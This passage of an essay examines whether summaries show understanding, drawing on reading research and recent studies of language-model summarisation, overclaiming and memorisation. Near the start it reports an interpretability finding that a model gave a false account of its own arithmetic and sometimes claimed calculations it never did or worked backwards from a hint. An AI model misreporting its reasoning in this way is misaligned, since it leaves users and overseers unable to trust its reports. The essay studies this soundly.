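A language model's explanation of its own method may not match how it produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the total at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

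When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace did not show these steps. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without such guidance.

This doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a reason to believe the answer or for a report of what happened in one's head. The schoolbook method is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. It is a false report of what the model did, but people are also poor at reporting how they do things quickly, and few could say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15. The model's method also worked outside sums in textbook form. The researchers found the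 same last-digit component active when the model filled in the date of an article in a list of references. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The case does show that a model's account of its own working is weak evidence of how it worked. In another, more worrying example from Anthropic, researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number that it couldn't easily calculate. It sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and newer models may well add differently. But they too learn from people's written explanations, so their accounts of how they reached an answer could still be inaccurate.

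### What probes can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a forester can infer past droughts from a tree's rings, even though the tree doesn't use that information.

Othello also illustrates a problem with powerful probes. A full list of moves determines the board, so a flexible enough probe could work out the board from the list without any help from Othello-GPT. If such a probe succeeds, it may have computed the board itself. This is why it mattered that linear probes, which can do very little by themselves, eventually succeeded too. As a check, Li's group also trained probes on random mixtures of the moves. They still found hints of a board-like layout, though it was much weaker and more jumbled than the one from the real network.

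A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. The first linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because they were trained to detect black and white. Liu's group acknowledge that a probe finds only what a researcher already knows to look for, which is a serious drawback when the question is whether a network has discovered something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the same situation can be read from the activations, standard probes can't show which one the network relies on. They instead test how a network extends a few examples to new cases, without using the activations.

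Changing a model's activations gives better evidence of how it produces an answer than reading them does. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found that features for Texas were active as it worked out the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. A memorised reply to the question wouldn't have changed like that. But an intervention can mislead if it pushes a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum shows that the feature can steer the model, but not how much it normally does.

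Methods for examining a model's computation are also hard to scale. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A scientific paper has thousands of words. Reviewing the field in July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann judged that such methods were still far from explaining everything that language models do. So for now, someone who thinks understanding depends on internal processes usually can't check the processes behind a particular summary.

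### When the right process is outvoted

Suppose researchers found a correct model of some subject inside a network, but the model had no effect on the network's answers. The network would understand the subject no better than the man who misapplies the law his brain encodes. Beckmann and Queloz accept this. They hold that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in what the network does.

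The case is harder when an internal model has some influence on the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general and another links Jordan to basketball. These paths don't conflict, so no error results. But in experiments on logical arguments, researchers found that a mechanism that correctly processed an argument's form was sometimes outweighed by others that responded to its content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions."

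Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't reveal whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts, and so can't justify trusting it as we trust a person who understands. This goes a little too far, because Block's arithmetic shows that breadth does rule out some explanations. But researchers have found that models do contain mechanisms of very different quality. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

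People also use shortcuts, and they tend to misjudge valid arguments whose conclusions they find unbelievable. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Many people rarely do, but the point helps with the committee. Suppose a logic student rejects the argument about vegetations, then sees her mistake when a friend rewrites it with letters in place of the nouns. She understood the principle and slipped. If she kept making the mistake however her friend put the argument, we would doubt that she had understood. To treat a model the same way, researchers would have to give it the same argument in many forms and use its answers to work out when its sound mechanism determines the result. So even someone who starts by looking inside the system has to test what it does.

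## What a summary shows about a human reader

Asking for a summary is one of the most common tests of comprehension in schools. Winograd (1983) questioned 75 American eighth-graders and 37 adults for *Strategic Difficulties in Summarizing Texts*, and about nine in ten said that school had at least sometimes required them to summarise what they read. The test is easy to set because the teacher doesn't have to write any questions. A good summary also has to cover the whole text, whereas a quiz covers only what the teacher thought to ask.

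Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposed that readers reduce a text to its gist as they read, whether or not anyone wants a summary. If that is right, teachers have a reason to use summaries to test comprehension, because they are asking to see something that comprehension has already produced.

### Deleting, generalising and constructing

Kintsch and van Dijk treated a text as a list of propositions, which are roughly its separate ideas. They described three operations that turn a long list into a short one. An invented paragraph shows how they work:

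> In April a school moved its lunch from noon to eleven. It rained that morning. Pupils left most of their carrots, beans and spinach. By two o'clock they were yawning and quarrelling over pencils. In May the head teacher called a meeting, rewrote the timetable and told the kitchen to serve lunch at noon again.

Deletion removes a proposition that the reader doesn't need to interpret a later one. The rain can be left out, but the move from noon to eleven has to stay because "again" makes no sense without it. Generalisation replaces several things with the category they belong to, so the carrots, beans and spinach become "vegetables". Construction replaces several facts with a larger fact that they normally make up, lead to or follow from. The meeting, the new timetable and the order to the kitchen become "the school reversed the change", and the yawning and quarrelling become "the pupils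 were tired and irritable".

The result might be: "A school moved lunch an hour earlier. Pupils left their vegetables and were tired and irritable by mid-afternoon, and the school reversed the change." That is 24 words instead of 55. A reader can keep applying the operations, with a stricter standard of relevance each time, until only a title remains, such as "A failed change to school lunch".

What is relevant in a text depends on the reader's goals. In Kintsch and van Dijk's example, someone who reads the stories in Boccaccio's *Decameron* to learn about the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy will come away with a different gist from someone who reads them for the plot. So two good summaries of the same text can differ a great deal, and a marker who doesn't know the reader's purpose may mistake an unusual summary for a bad one.

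People also apply the operations in reverse when they retell a text. Someone who remembers only that Peter went to Paris by train may add that he bought a ticket at the station, which is plausible but may be false. Much of the detail in a retelling can therefore come from the reader's general knowledge.

On this model, readers have to condense because they can keep only a little in mind at once. They take in a few propositions at a time and carry a handful over to connect with the next batch. Kintsch and van Dijk carried over four in their worked example. Each time a reader processes a proposition, there is some probability p that they will store it and later reproduce it. If they process it k times, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.3, the reader has a 30% chance of reproducing a proposition processed once and a 76% chance of reproducing one processed four times. In earlier experiments,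 people had recalled central propositions two or three times as often as minor ones, a gap of about this size.

Kintsch and van Dijk's model describes well what a summary keeps, but it has a large gap. They wrote out the propositions by hand, relied on intuition to decide which ones a reader could generalise, and set aside the question of how readers draw inferences. So the model doesn't explain how a reader who has never seen a school timetable could tell that the head teacher was reversing the change.

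### What the text states and what it is about

Van Dijk and Kintsch later separated two things a reader may take away from a text. The textbase is a mental record of the ideas in the text and how the writer connected them. The situation model is a mental picture of what the text is about, combined with what the reader already knows.

A reader with a good textbase for the paragraph about lunch can report that the pupils left their vegetables and that lunch went back to noon. A reader with a good situation model pictures children who aren't hungry at eleven and are very hungry by two, although the word "hungry" doesn't appear. She can also work out that a snack at half past one might have prevented the quarrels but wouldn't have got the vegetables eaten. Hills holds that a person who understands must be able to handle changed cases like this one. According to Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), many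 researchers by then equated comprehending a text with building a coherent situation model.

In the 1990s the psychologist Danielle McNamara, with Kintsch and others, tested whether one could occur without the other. In one experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. Another used four versions, which separately varied how well neighbouring sentences connected and how clear the overall theme was, and it took account of how much the readers already knew. The researchers made a text more coherent by replacing pronouns with nouns, adding explanations that linked new ideas to familiar ones, and putting in headings. In the paragraph about lunch, a more coherent version might begin the third sentence with "Because they were not yet hungry at eleven".

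McNamara's group measured the textbase through recall of stated ideas and questions about stated facts. They measured the situation model through problem-solving, inference questions, and a task in which readers sorted key words into groups. They expected knowledgeable readers to build better situation models from the less coherent text, because these readers would have to fill its gaps from what they knew.

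Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, found three patterns on the situation-model measures in this research. In some cases, coherence made no difference. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, while the rest did equally well with both. In one set of results, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text and readers with little knowledge did worse with it. So knowledgeable readers sometimes, but not always, learn more from a version of a text that is harder to follow and repeat.

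In an earlier study using *Star Trek*, Long and her colleague Chantel Prat found a clearer case of readers who scored the same but apparently remembered the text differently. Students read a short story set in that fictional world and then picked out its sentences from a list that also contained sentences from another story. Those who knew a lot about *Star Trek* did no better than those who knew little. But when students said how they recognised each sentence, the knowledgeable ones more often reported a vivid memory of reading it, rather than just a sense of familiarity. They showed no such advantage on a chapter from a psychology textbook. The evidence is indirect because it depends on the theory that vivid recollection comes from building a situation model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the students' reports could instead reflect a single kind of memory that is stronger in some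 cases.

It isn't obvious whether a summary measures a reader's textbase or situation model. McNamara's group treated recall of a text's themes, but not of its stated ideas, as a measure of the situation model. But if the writer states the theme in the opening sentence, a reader can repeat it from the textbase alone. The reader has to work out the theme when the writer leaves it unstated.

### Copying and deleting

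This difference is central to Brown and Day (1983), *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*. They rewrote two geography passages of about 500 words, one on how plants and animals survive in deserts and one on the harm that noise does. Some paragraphs had a topic sentence that stated the main point. Brown and Day removed it from others, so that a good summariser would have to invent one. They gave the passages to 18 fifth-graders, 16 seventh-graders, 13 tenth-graders and 20 university students, who read each passage three times and kept it in front of them while summarising it.

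In Brown and Day's study, even fifth-graders left out trivial and repeated material at least 90% of the time. Inventing a topic sentence was far harder. Fifth-graders hardly ever did it, tenth-graders did it in about a third of the places that called for it, and university students did it in about half. Two graduate students who had taught college writing did it in 84%, but they had been picked partly because they summarised well.

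The younger pupils mostly followed what Brown and Day call the copy-delete strategy. They went through the text in order, decided whether to keep or drop each piece, and copied what they kept almost word for word. Applied to the paragraph about lunch, this might give: "In April a school moved its lunch from noon to eleven. Pupils left most of their carrots, beans and spinach. In May the head teacher told the kitchen to serve lunch at noon again." This is accurate, and a busy teacher might accept it. But a pupil could write it without knowing why the hour of a meal would affect appetite. She could even leave out the rain without knowing why it is irrelevant, just by noticing that no other sentence mentions it.

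Brown and Day say that the strategy persists because it produces something "recognizably a summary", which teachers accept. They also tested 20 junior college students, none with a diagnosed reading problem. These students cut 92% of the trivial material, almost the same share as the university students, but handled topic sentences only about as well as seventh-graders. A marker who checked only whether a summary left out the right things could not have told the junior college students from the university students.

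Brown and Day didn't test comprehension separately, however, so the children who copied may have understood the passages well. Winograd did test it, with 36 poor readers, 39 good readers and 37 adults, who read passages of about 340 words. After each one they answered five multiple-choice questions from memory, then wrote a 60-word summary with the passage in view. They also rated how important each sentence was. He sorted what they wrote by how they had used the original sentences.

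| What the writer did | Poor readers | Good readers | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or paraphrased a single sentence | 48% | 39% | 25% |
| Combined two or more sentences into one | 25% | 38% | 64% |
| Strung pieces of several sentences together loosely | 23% | 17% | 0% |
| Wrote a new sentence to cover a paragraph or more | 4% | 6% | 11% |

Better readers did more combining and less copying, but the children's answers to the questions were only loosely related to these skills. After Winograd controlled for non-verbal intelligence and for how quickly and accurately each child could read words aloud, the child's ability to judge which sentences adults would find important explained about 5% of the variation in question scores. The use of combinations and new sentences explained under 4%, which wasn't statistically significant. These figures may understate the connection, because the average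 score was about four out of five, which left little room for differences. The questions also covered only facts stated in the passage, so they measured the textbase.

Winograd found that poor readers made little use of their own judgments of importance when they wrote summaries, which makes it harder to treat a summary as a record of what its author grasped. The sentences they picked as most important came about equally from every part of the passage, yet they took 44% of the ideas in their summaries from the first quarter. Across the group, the importance they gave a sentence had a correlation of only 0.19 with how often they included it, compared with 0.75 for the adults.

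In *Attention Flows*, a comparison of summaries of novels by people and by language models, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) call a summary a "trace" of the comprehension process that produced it. That seems fair for the adults in Winograd's study, but the poor readers' summaries partly reflected a habit of starting at the top of the text and continuing until they reached the word limit.

A bad summary is weak evidence that a child didn't understand the text, because she may just be bad at summarising. A good summary is stronger evidence that she did understand it, and how much stronger depends on what she had to do to produce it.

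### A marker that ignores word order

Automatic grading shows how little of a summary a marker may need to consider. Latent semantic analysis is a statistical method that counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large collection of texts. It then compresses this table of counts so that each word has a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar passages have similar lists. To grade a summary, a program adds up the lists for its words and measures how close the total is to the total for the original text, or for summaries that people have already marked.

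Addition gives the same total in any order. Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "Tanzania" as (2, 1), "invaded" as (0, 3) and "Uganda" as (1, 2). Then "Tanzania invaded Uganda" and "Uganda invaded Tanzania" both add up to (3, 6), so the method can't detect FRUMP's mistake of reversing who invaded whom.

In the 1990s the psychologist Thomas Landauer and his colleagues used latent semantic analysis to grade students' essays, and Walter Kintsch's group later used it on schoolchildren's summaries. Its marks agreed with those of human markers about as closely as the human markers agreed with one another.

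Word order matters to comprehension, but the program can probably ignore it and still agree with human markers because students who know enough to use the right words usually put them in the right order too. This holds only as long as students write their summaries in the normal way. A student who knew how the program worked could list the key terms alphabetically and get a good mark. Agreement with human markers also doesn't correct for anything the markers miss, and Brown and Day's work suggests that they often miss copying.

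### Why people can hardly fake a summary

Suppose a student reads an 8,000-word paper, hands it back and writes a sound one-page summary with an invigilator present. By far the most likely explanation is that she understood the paper. Few people could memorise 8,000 words in an evening and cut them down afterwards, the invigilator can stop her from using someone else's summary, and a guess would hardly ever be right about the paper's aim, method and result.

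The strength of this argument depends on how often people who don't comprehend a text can still summarise it well. In an imaginary class of 100, 60 students comprehended the paper. If 50 of those 60 write a good summary and only 4 of the other 40 do, then 50 of the 54 good summaries, or 93%, come from students who comprehended it. If everyone can keep the paper on the desk, and 24 of the 40 write a good summary by copying and deleting, the figure falls to 50 out of 74, or 68%. The same students comprehended the paper in both cases, but a good summary is weaker evidence of comprehension in the second because it is easier to write one without comprehending the paper.

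People who read a long story mostly remember the outline and forget the details. A language model has the text word for word in its context window, so it doesn't need to memorise it or reduce it to a gist. Hicke and colleagues could give each of their models the full text of any of 150 novels, the longest of which is 488,101 tokens. Borrowing is harder to rule out with a model too, because its internal memory may include other people's summaries of a well-known text. Hicke and colleagues also asked for summaries after giving the models only the title and author.

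A person in an examination room can hardly write a good summary of a paper without comprehending it, because of human memory and the rules of the room. Neither applies to an AI system, so the same can't be assumed of it. This doesn't show that the system comprehends nothing. But nobody can apply the 93% figure for students to it, because nobody knows in advance how often a system that fails to comprehend a paper would still summarise it well.

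Even a machine may not make good use of a text it has in view. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model answered 72.6% of questions correctly when given a document of about 15,000 tokens, and 85.9% when it also had a summary it had written with the question in mind. Models still benefit from condensing a text, but they don't depend on it as people do.

Teachers who worry about copying tell students to use their own words. This works because people find it difficult to reword a passage they haven't followed. Language models reword fluently because they have trained on an enormous amount of paraphrase, so fresh wording is much weaker evidence that they understand. It is harder to state a point that the writer only implied, such as that the pupils in a passage weren't hungry at eleven. Even then, someone judging a machine would want to know whether anybody had already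 written that point down.

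## What a summary shows about an AI system

Suppose a hospital manager pastes this invented abstract into a chatbot and asks for a one-sentence summary:

> We assigned 84 nurses on night shifts to either a 20-minute nap or an ordinary break at 3 a.m., and tested their drug calculations at 6 a.m. Nurses who napped made a third fewer errors. Among nurses over 50, the nap made no difference.

The chatbot could copy a sentence from the text, such as "Nurses who napped made a third fewer errors." Programs have summarised this way for decades, for example by scoring each sentence on its position and on how many of the text's most common words it contains. The chatbot could also restate the findings in new words, such as "A short nap on a night shift cut younger nurses' mistakes but did nothing for the over-50s." The abstract doesn't mention younger nurses, so a system can write this only by combining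 the overall improvement with the exception to it. Or the chatbot could recall a sentence like "Short naps improve performance on night shifts" from its training. Many people have written about naps and night work, so it could produce that sentence without using the abstract.

A single summary can mix all three. Recall is the biggest problem for anyone using summaries to test comprehension, because a system can recall material without reading the text it is summarizing.

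### Famous books, with and without the text

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization: Reading or Remembering, Which Is Better?* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues measured how well models can summarize books from memory. They chose 25 famous out-of-copyright books and two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose context windows could hold any of the books. Each model wrote ten detailed plot summaries of every book. It wrote five from only the title and the author's name, and five from the full text without the title, with an instruction not to use anything it already knew about the book.

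The researchers then paired each summary from memory with each summary from the text, which made 25 pairs per book, and asked a model which summary in each pair was more complete. A pair scored 1 if the model chose the summary from memory, −1 if it chose the one from the text and 0 for a tie, so a book could score from −25 to 25. Both models judged their own summaries and each other's.

The full text usually won. The average score across the 25 books was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many individual books scored below −20. But memory did as well or better for some combinations on four books:

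- On *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*, Gemini's summaries from memory won easily, with scores from 19 to 25. GPT-4.1's scores on the same two books ran from −3 to −25.
- On *Ulysses*, memory won for most combinations, though the scores moved a lot when the researchers made the models' choice of words more random.
- On *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words, memory scored above 20 for some combinations.

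Fu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the middle of a very long text, and that summarizing from memory avoids this problem. This explanation fits *The Count of Monte Cristo* but not *Hamlet*, which is short. They also read some of the summaries themselves and found that when Gemini summarized *The Divine Comedy* from the text, the summary was sometimes incomplete, although Gemini hadn't reached its length limit. Gemini tended to summarize books chapter by chapter, and the poem has a hundred cantos.

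The judges were asked which summary was more complete, not more accurate, and they saw the two summaries without the book. An invented event could therefore have counted in a summary's favour. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge is also hard to enforce, since a model that knows *Pride and Prejudice* will recognise its first sentence. So the experiment compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from both memory and the text. For most of the books the text added a lot, which shows that the models were using it.

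Summarising from memory also doesn't always mean a lack of understanding. The models had almost certainly trained on the novels themselves as well as on study guides to them, and we don't think a woman understands *Hamlet* any less because she summarises it from memory. But it is hard to tell whether a good summary from memory draws on the work itself or on the hundreds of summaries other people had already written.

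### Where the models put their emphasis

Hicke and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger scale and looked at what the summaries covered. Nine models each summarised 150 novels under four conditions, with or without the full text and with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries, producing 5,400 summaries. The researchers compared these with Wikipedia's own plot summaries. A model matched every sentence in every summary to the chapters it described.

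| Summaries | Chapters that no sentence described | Sentences that matched no chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 9% |
| Models with the full text | 27% | 5% |
| Models with only title and author | 42% | 23% |

The figures for models are for prompts without the guidelines, because the guidelines made little difference. The 23% in the last row includes events that the smaller models made up. Wikipedia's unmatched sentences often gave background, such as the year a story takes place. The largest models came closest to people. GPT-5.4 skipped only 17% of chapters on average, even though it wrote half of its summaries without the text.

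On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 100, the models' summaries scored between 1.9 and 6.8 against Wikipedia's summary of the same novel, while Wikipedia's summaries of two different novels scored 1.2 against each other. These low scores rule out copying, but a model could still have taken its whole account of a plot from Wikipedia and reworded it.

The Wikipedia editors spread their sentences fairly evenly across each novel. Most of the models gave more space to the ending, and larger models did so more. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at its end, the average summary sentence fell at 0.54 for the editors and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shift is small, but it was larger when the models had the text. They averaged 0.57 with the full text and 0.53 with only the title, almost the same as the editors.

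One possible explanation is that a model working from the title draws partly on summaries that people wrote, so its emphasis resembles theirs. If so, a summary that closely matches human emphasis may be a sign that the model is recalling other summaries rather than reading the text. Hicke and colleagues didn't test this. Title-only summaries are also shorter and patchier, which could affect the average.

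The study also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the context window influences the next token, in one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four of the novels. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter with the most weight was one described by the summary sentence in at least 86% of cases. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this was true in at most a third of cases. This model therefore seems to have had trouble locating the relevant chapter in a long book, though larger models may not.

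### Summaries that claim more than the study found

A summary of a novel can leave out a subplot without misleading anyone much. A summary of a scientific paper can go badly wrong by dropping three words. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a claim. Applied to the nap trial, they would be:

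- turning a result about certain people into one about a whole category ("napping nurses make fewer errors");
- moving a result from the past into the present ("a nap makes no difference after 50");
- turning a finding into advice ("hospitals should let night staff nap").

In one case, researchers concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, the model LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

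The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, or of their summaries, contained at least one broad claim of these kinds. The last column is for summaries written with a prompt instructing the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
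| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. Across the whole study, Claude was the only model family whose summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests medical research for doctors. These didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so this doesn't mean that broad claims were nearly five times as common. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, their odds would be 1 to 1. The models' odds would then be 4.85 to 1, meaning that 83% of their summaries contained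 one.

This is a large effect, but some of the changes included in it are minor. In one example, "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them, which many cardiologists would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original text, which is reasonable if somebody has asked for a summary of it, but they did not check whether the broader claims were true. The comparison with experts covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and doctors writing for other doctors are probably more careful than the average journalist.

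### Newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a similar tendency in more recent models, though they tested rewriting instead of summarising. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then checked whether the new versions sounded more or less certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty. When asked to write the finding as it might appear in *The New York Times*, two of the models changed it in about 75% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The effect can also grow with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain the first time it paraphrased them, and 40% by the fifth.

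These percentages are rough, because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues had another model make the judgements, after finding that it matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people inflate about 30% of scientific findings when they report them in the media, so the problem isn't unique to machines.

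*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI and human summaries. It tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese web novels, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union laws. For each of 1,820 texts, three people ranked six summaries without knowing that one was by a human. The human summary ranked above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for how much they conveyed and how faithful they were. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher than the human summaries for coherence.

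That pattern matters for informal tests because a reader who hasn't read the source can judge only the summary's coherence. A manager who sees only the summary of the nap trial can tell whether it reads well, but not whether it leaves out the nurses over 50.

Some of the published human summaries may have been in the models' training data, so Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI help. The human lead in content grew for every kind of text, so it didn't depend on the particular summaries that came with each collection. The test doesn't show how much the models had recalled, because it used the same public source texts as before.

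Other results favour the models. In *SciZoom* (2026), human checkers judged 91.7% of AI-written statements of papers' contributions fully supported by the papers, and none unsupported. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, but it tested only one document, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The *SciZoom* figure is impressive but measures only whether what a summary contains is correct. A statement such as "Nurses who napped made a third fewer errors" can be fully supported and still leave out something important.

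Even a summary's faithfulness score depends on what the summary is checked against. When Liu and colleagues checked summaries of scientific papers against the papers alone, every model scored higher than the human writers. The models averaged about 0.74 and the people 0.69. The people had written for the public and added background that was true but wasn't in the papers. When the researchers also allowed evidence from the web, the human score recovered.

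### Misreading, training or a different purpose

A chatbot might reduce the nap trial to "Naps reduce nurses' errors" for different reasons, and the summary would be the same in each case. It may have failed to connect the last sentence of the abstract with the one before. It may have connected them but dropped the exception because its training rewarded short, confident sentences. Or it may have treated the exception as a detail that a busy manager wouldn't want.

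The best evidence that comprehension fails comes from long texts. When Liu and colleagues sorted their scientific papers by length, human summaries outscored the models' on how much they conveyed by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. The models' summaries scored slightly higher on coherence for short papers, but the human ones scored higher for long papers. A failure to combine information from distant parts of a text would explain this pattern, as well as Qwen's trouble with *Rookwood*. It is hard to see why length would matter so much if the models' only problem were a tendency to write confident prose.

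Overgeneralising looks more like a product of training than of weak comprehension. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate replies during training prefer confident and widely applicable ones, so models learn to leave out qualifications. If weak comprehension were the cause, newer and more capable models should have done better, but most of the newer ones did worse. Results also differed between developers. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim that the original lacked to 48 of its 100 medical summaries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to only 14. That gap seems too large to come from a difference in how well the two models understood medical research.

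Recent models can also err in the opposite direction, which is the clearest sign that training and instructions matter. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original authors' claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened 12% and retracted almost none. When the researchers asked only for polishing, GPT-6 Astra added no more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had. The model was therefore adjusting the certainty it expressed to what the request seemed to call for.

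Another finding by Liao and colleagues supports crediting GPT-6 Astra with some comprehension. The model had seen only one paragraph of each paper. Two PhD students checked a sample of its changes against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected claims that were in fact overstated, which is hard to do by rewording. Most of the qualifications it added, however, told a careful reader nothing new.

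No simple account of training explains all the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting a model to choose its most probable next word cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made models overstate certainty more often. Telling models to preserve the original meaning helped somewhat in the second study but backfired in the first. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether a model told to avoid inaccuracies is like a person told not to think of a pink elephant, but nobody has tested this.

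Different priorities could explain the summaries of novels. Someone who asks what happens in a book may well care most about how it ends, and Wikipedia's editors follow their own conventions. As Kintsch and van Dijk pointed out, a good gist depends on the reader's goals, so we can't call a difference in emphasis a mistake until we know who the summary is for. Different goals don't excuse the dulaglutide summary, because it helps no reader to be told that a drug is safe when the researchers had concluded only that it worked better than a placebo.

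An examiner can often tell these explanations apart by asking one more question. Suppose the manager asks, "On this evidence, would a nap help a nurse of 58?" If the chatbot says no and cites the result for older nurses, it had taken in the exception and chosen to leave it out, or could at least use it when it mattered. If it says yes with the abstract still in its context window, it probably failed to connect the two findings when it wrote the summary. None of these studies asked follow-up questions like this about its summaries.

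### Making the test harder to pass without reading

The title-only summary is the most useful control because it is so easy to run. Suppose a marker lists 20 points that a good summary of the full nap paper should contain. A chatbot gets seven of them from the title alone, by recall or guesswork, and 18 when given the paper. The paper has supplied 11 of the 13 points that the chatbot couldn't produce without it. For a famous novel, the same chatbot might get 16 points from the title and 18 from the text, so the same final score would show very little about its reading. Teachers never needed this control for pupils reading a text for the first time.

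Testing a system on a text it has never seen removes most of the recall, but somebody has to check that the text is new. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, describes five checks. The researchers asked each model to name the work from its first 300 words, supply a character's name that had been hidden in a short passage, give the exact words that followed a 60-word opening, predict the ending from the title and set-up, and say whether it knew the story by its title and author. They kept a story only if no model showed any memory of it. With a new research paper, an examiner would also have to switch off web search, since other people may have summarised the paper within hours.

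Even a brand-new paper usually comes with a summary, its abstract. A chatbot can produce a good summary of an 8,000-word paper by rewording the 200-word abstract. The examiner should therefore delete the abstract and the conclusion before asking for a summary, much as Brown and Day deleted topic sentences to see whether pupils could supply their own.

Altering a text tests whether a system's output depends on the text or on prior expectations. *LastingBench* (2025) does this with questions about documents. It finds the passages a model needs in order to answer, rewrites them in several ways that contradict the model's memory, and keeps the version that conflicts with it most. An examiner could test summaries the same way, by changing the ending of a novel or by changing a reported result so that the nurses who napped made a third *more* errors. A system that still writes that naps helped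 is relying on its expectations rather than the text.

A system that only rewords each sentence could pass that test, however, because the altered sentence contains the new result. The examiner could make it harder by leaving the results alone and adding one line to the methods: "Nurses in the nap group took a shorter and easier version of the test." That line makes the comparison worthless, but the paper never states this. A reader who understood how the parts of the study depend on one another would put the problem first in the summary, while one who condensed the paper a paragraph at a time would report that the nap group made a third fewer errors and might mention the shorter test as a detail.

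We can also judge a summary by what somebody else can do with it. When Xia and colleagues replaced each long document with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3% as long, the share of questions that their model answered correctly rose from 72.6% to 93.0%. The summaries were clearly good, but Claude had seen each question when it wrote the summary, so the summary may have nearly supplied the answer. In a fair test, somebody else would write the questions and withhold them until the summary was finished.

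### Asking what the summary left out

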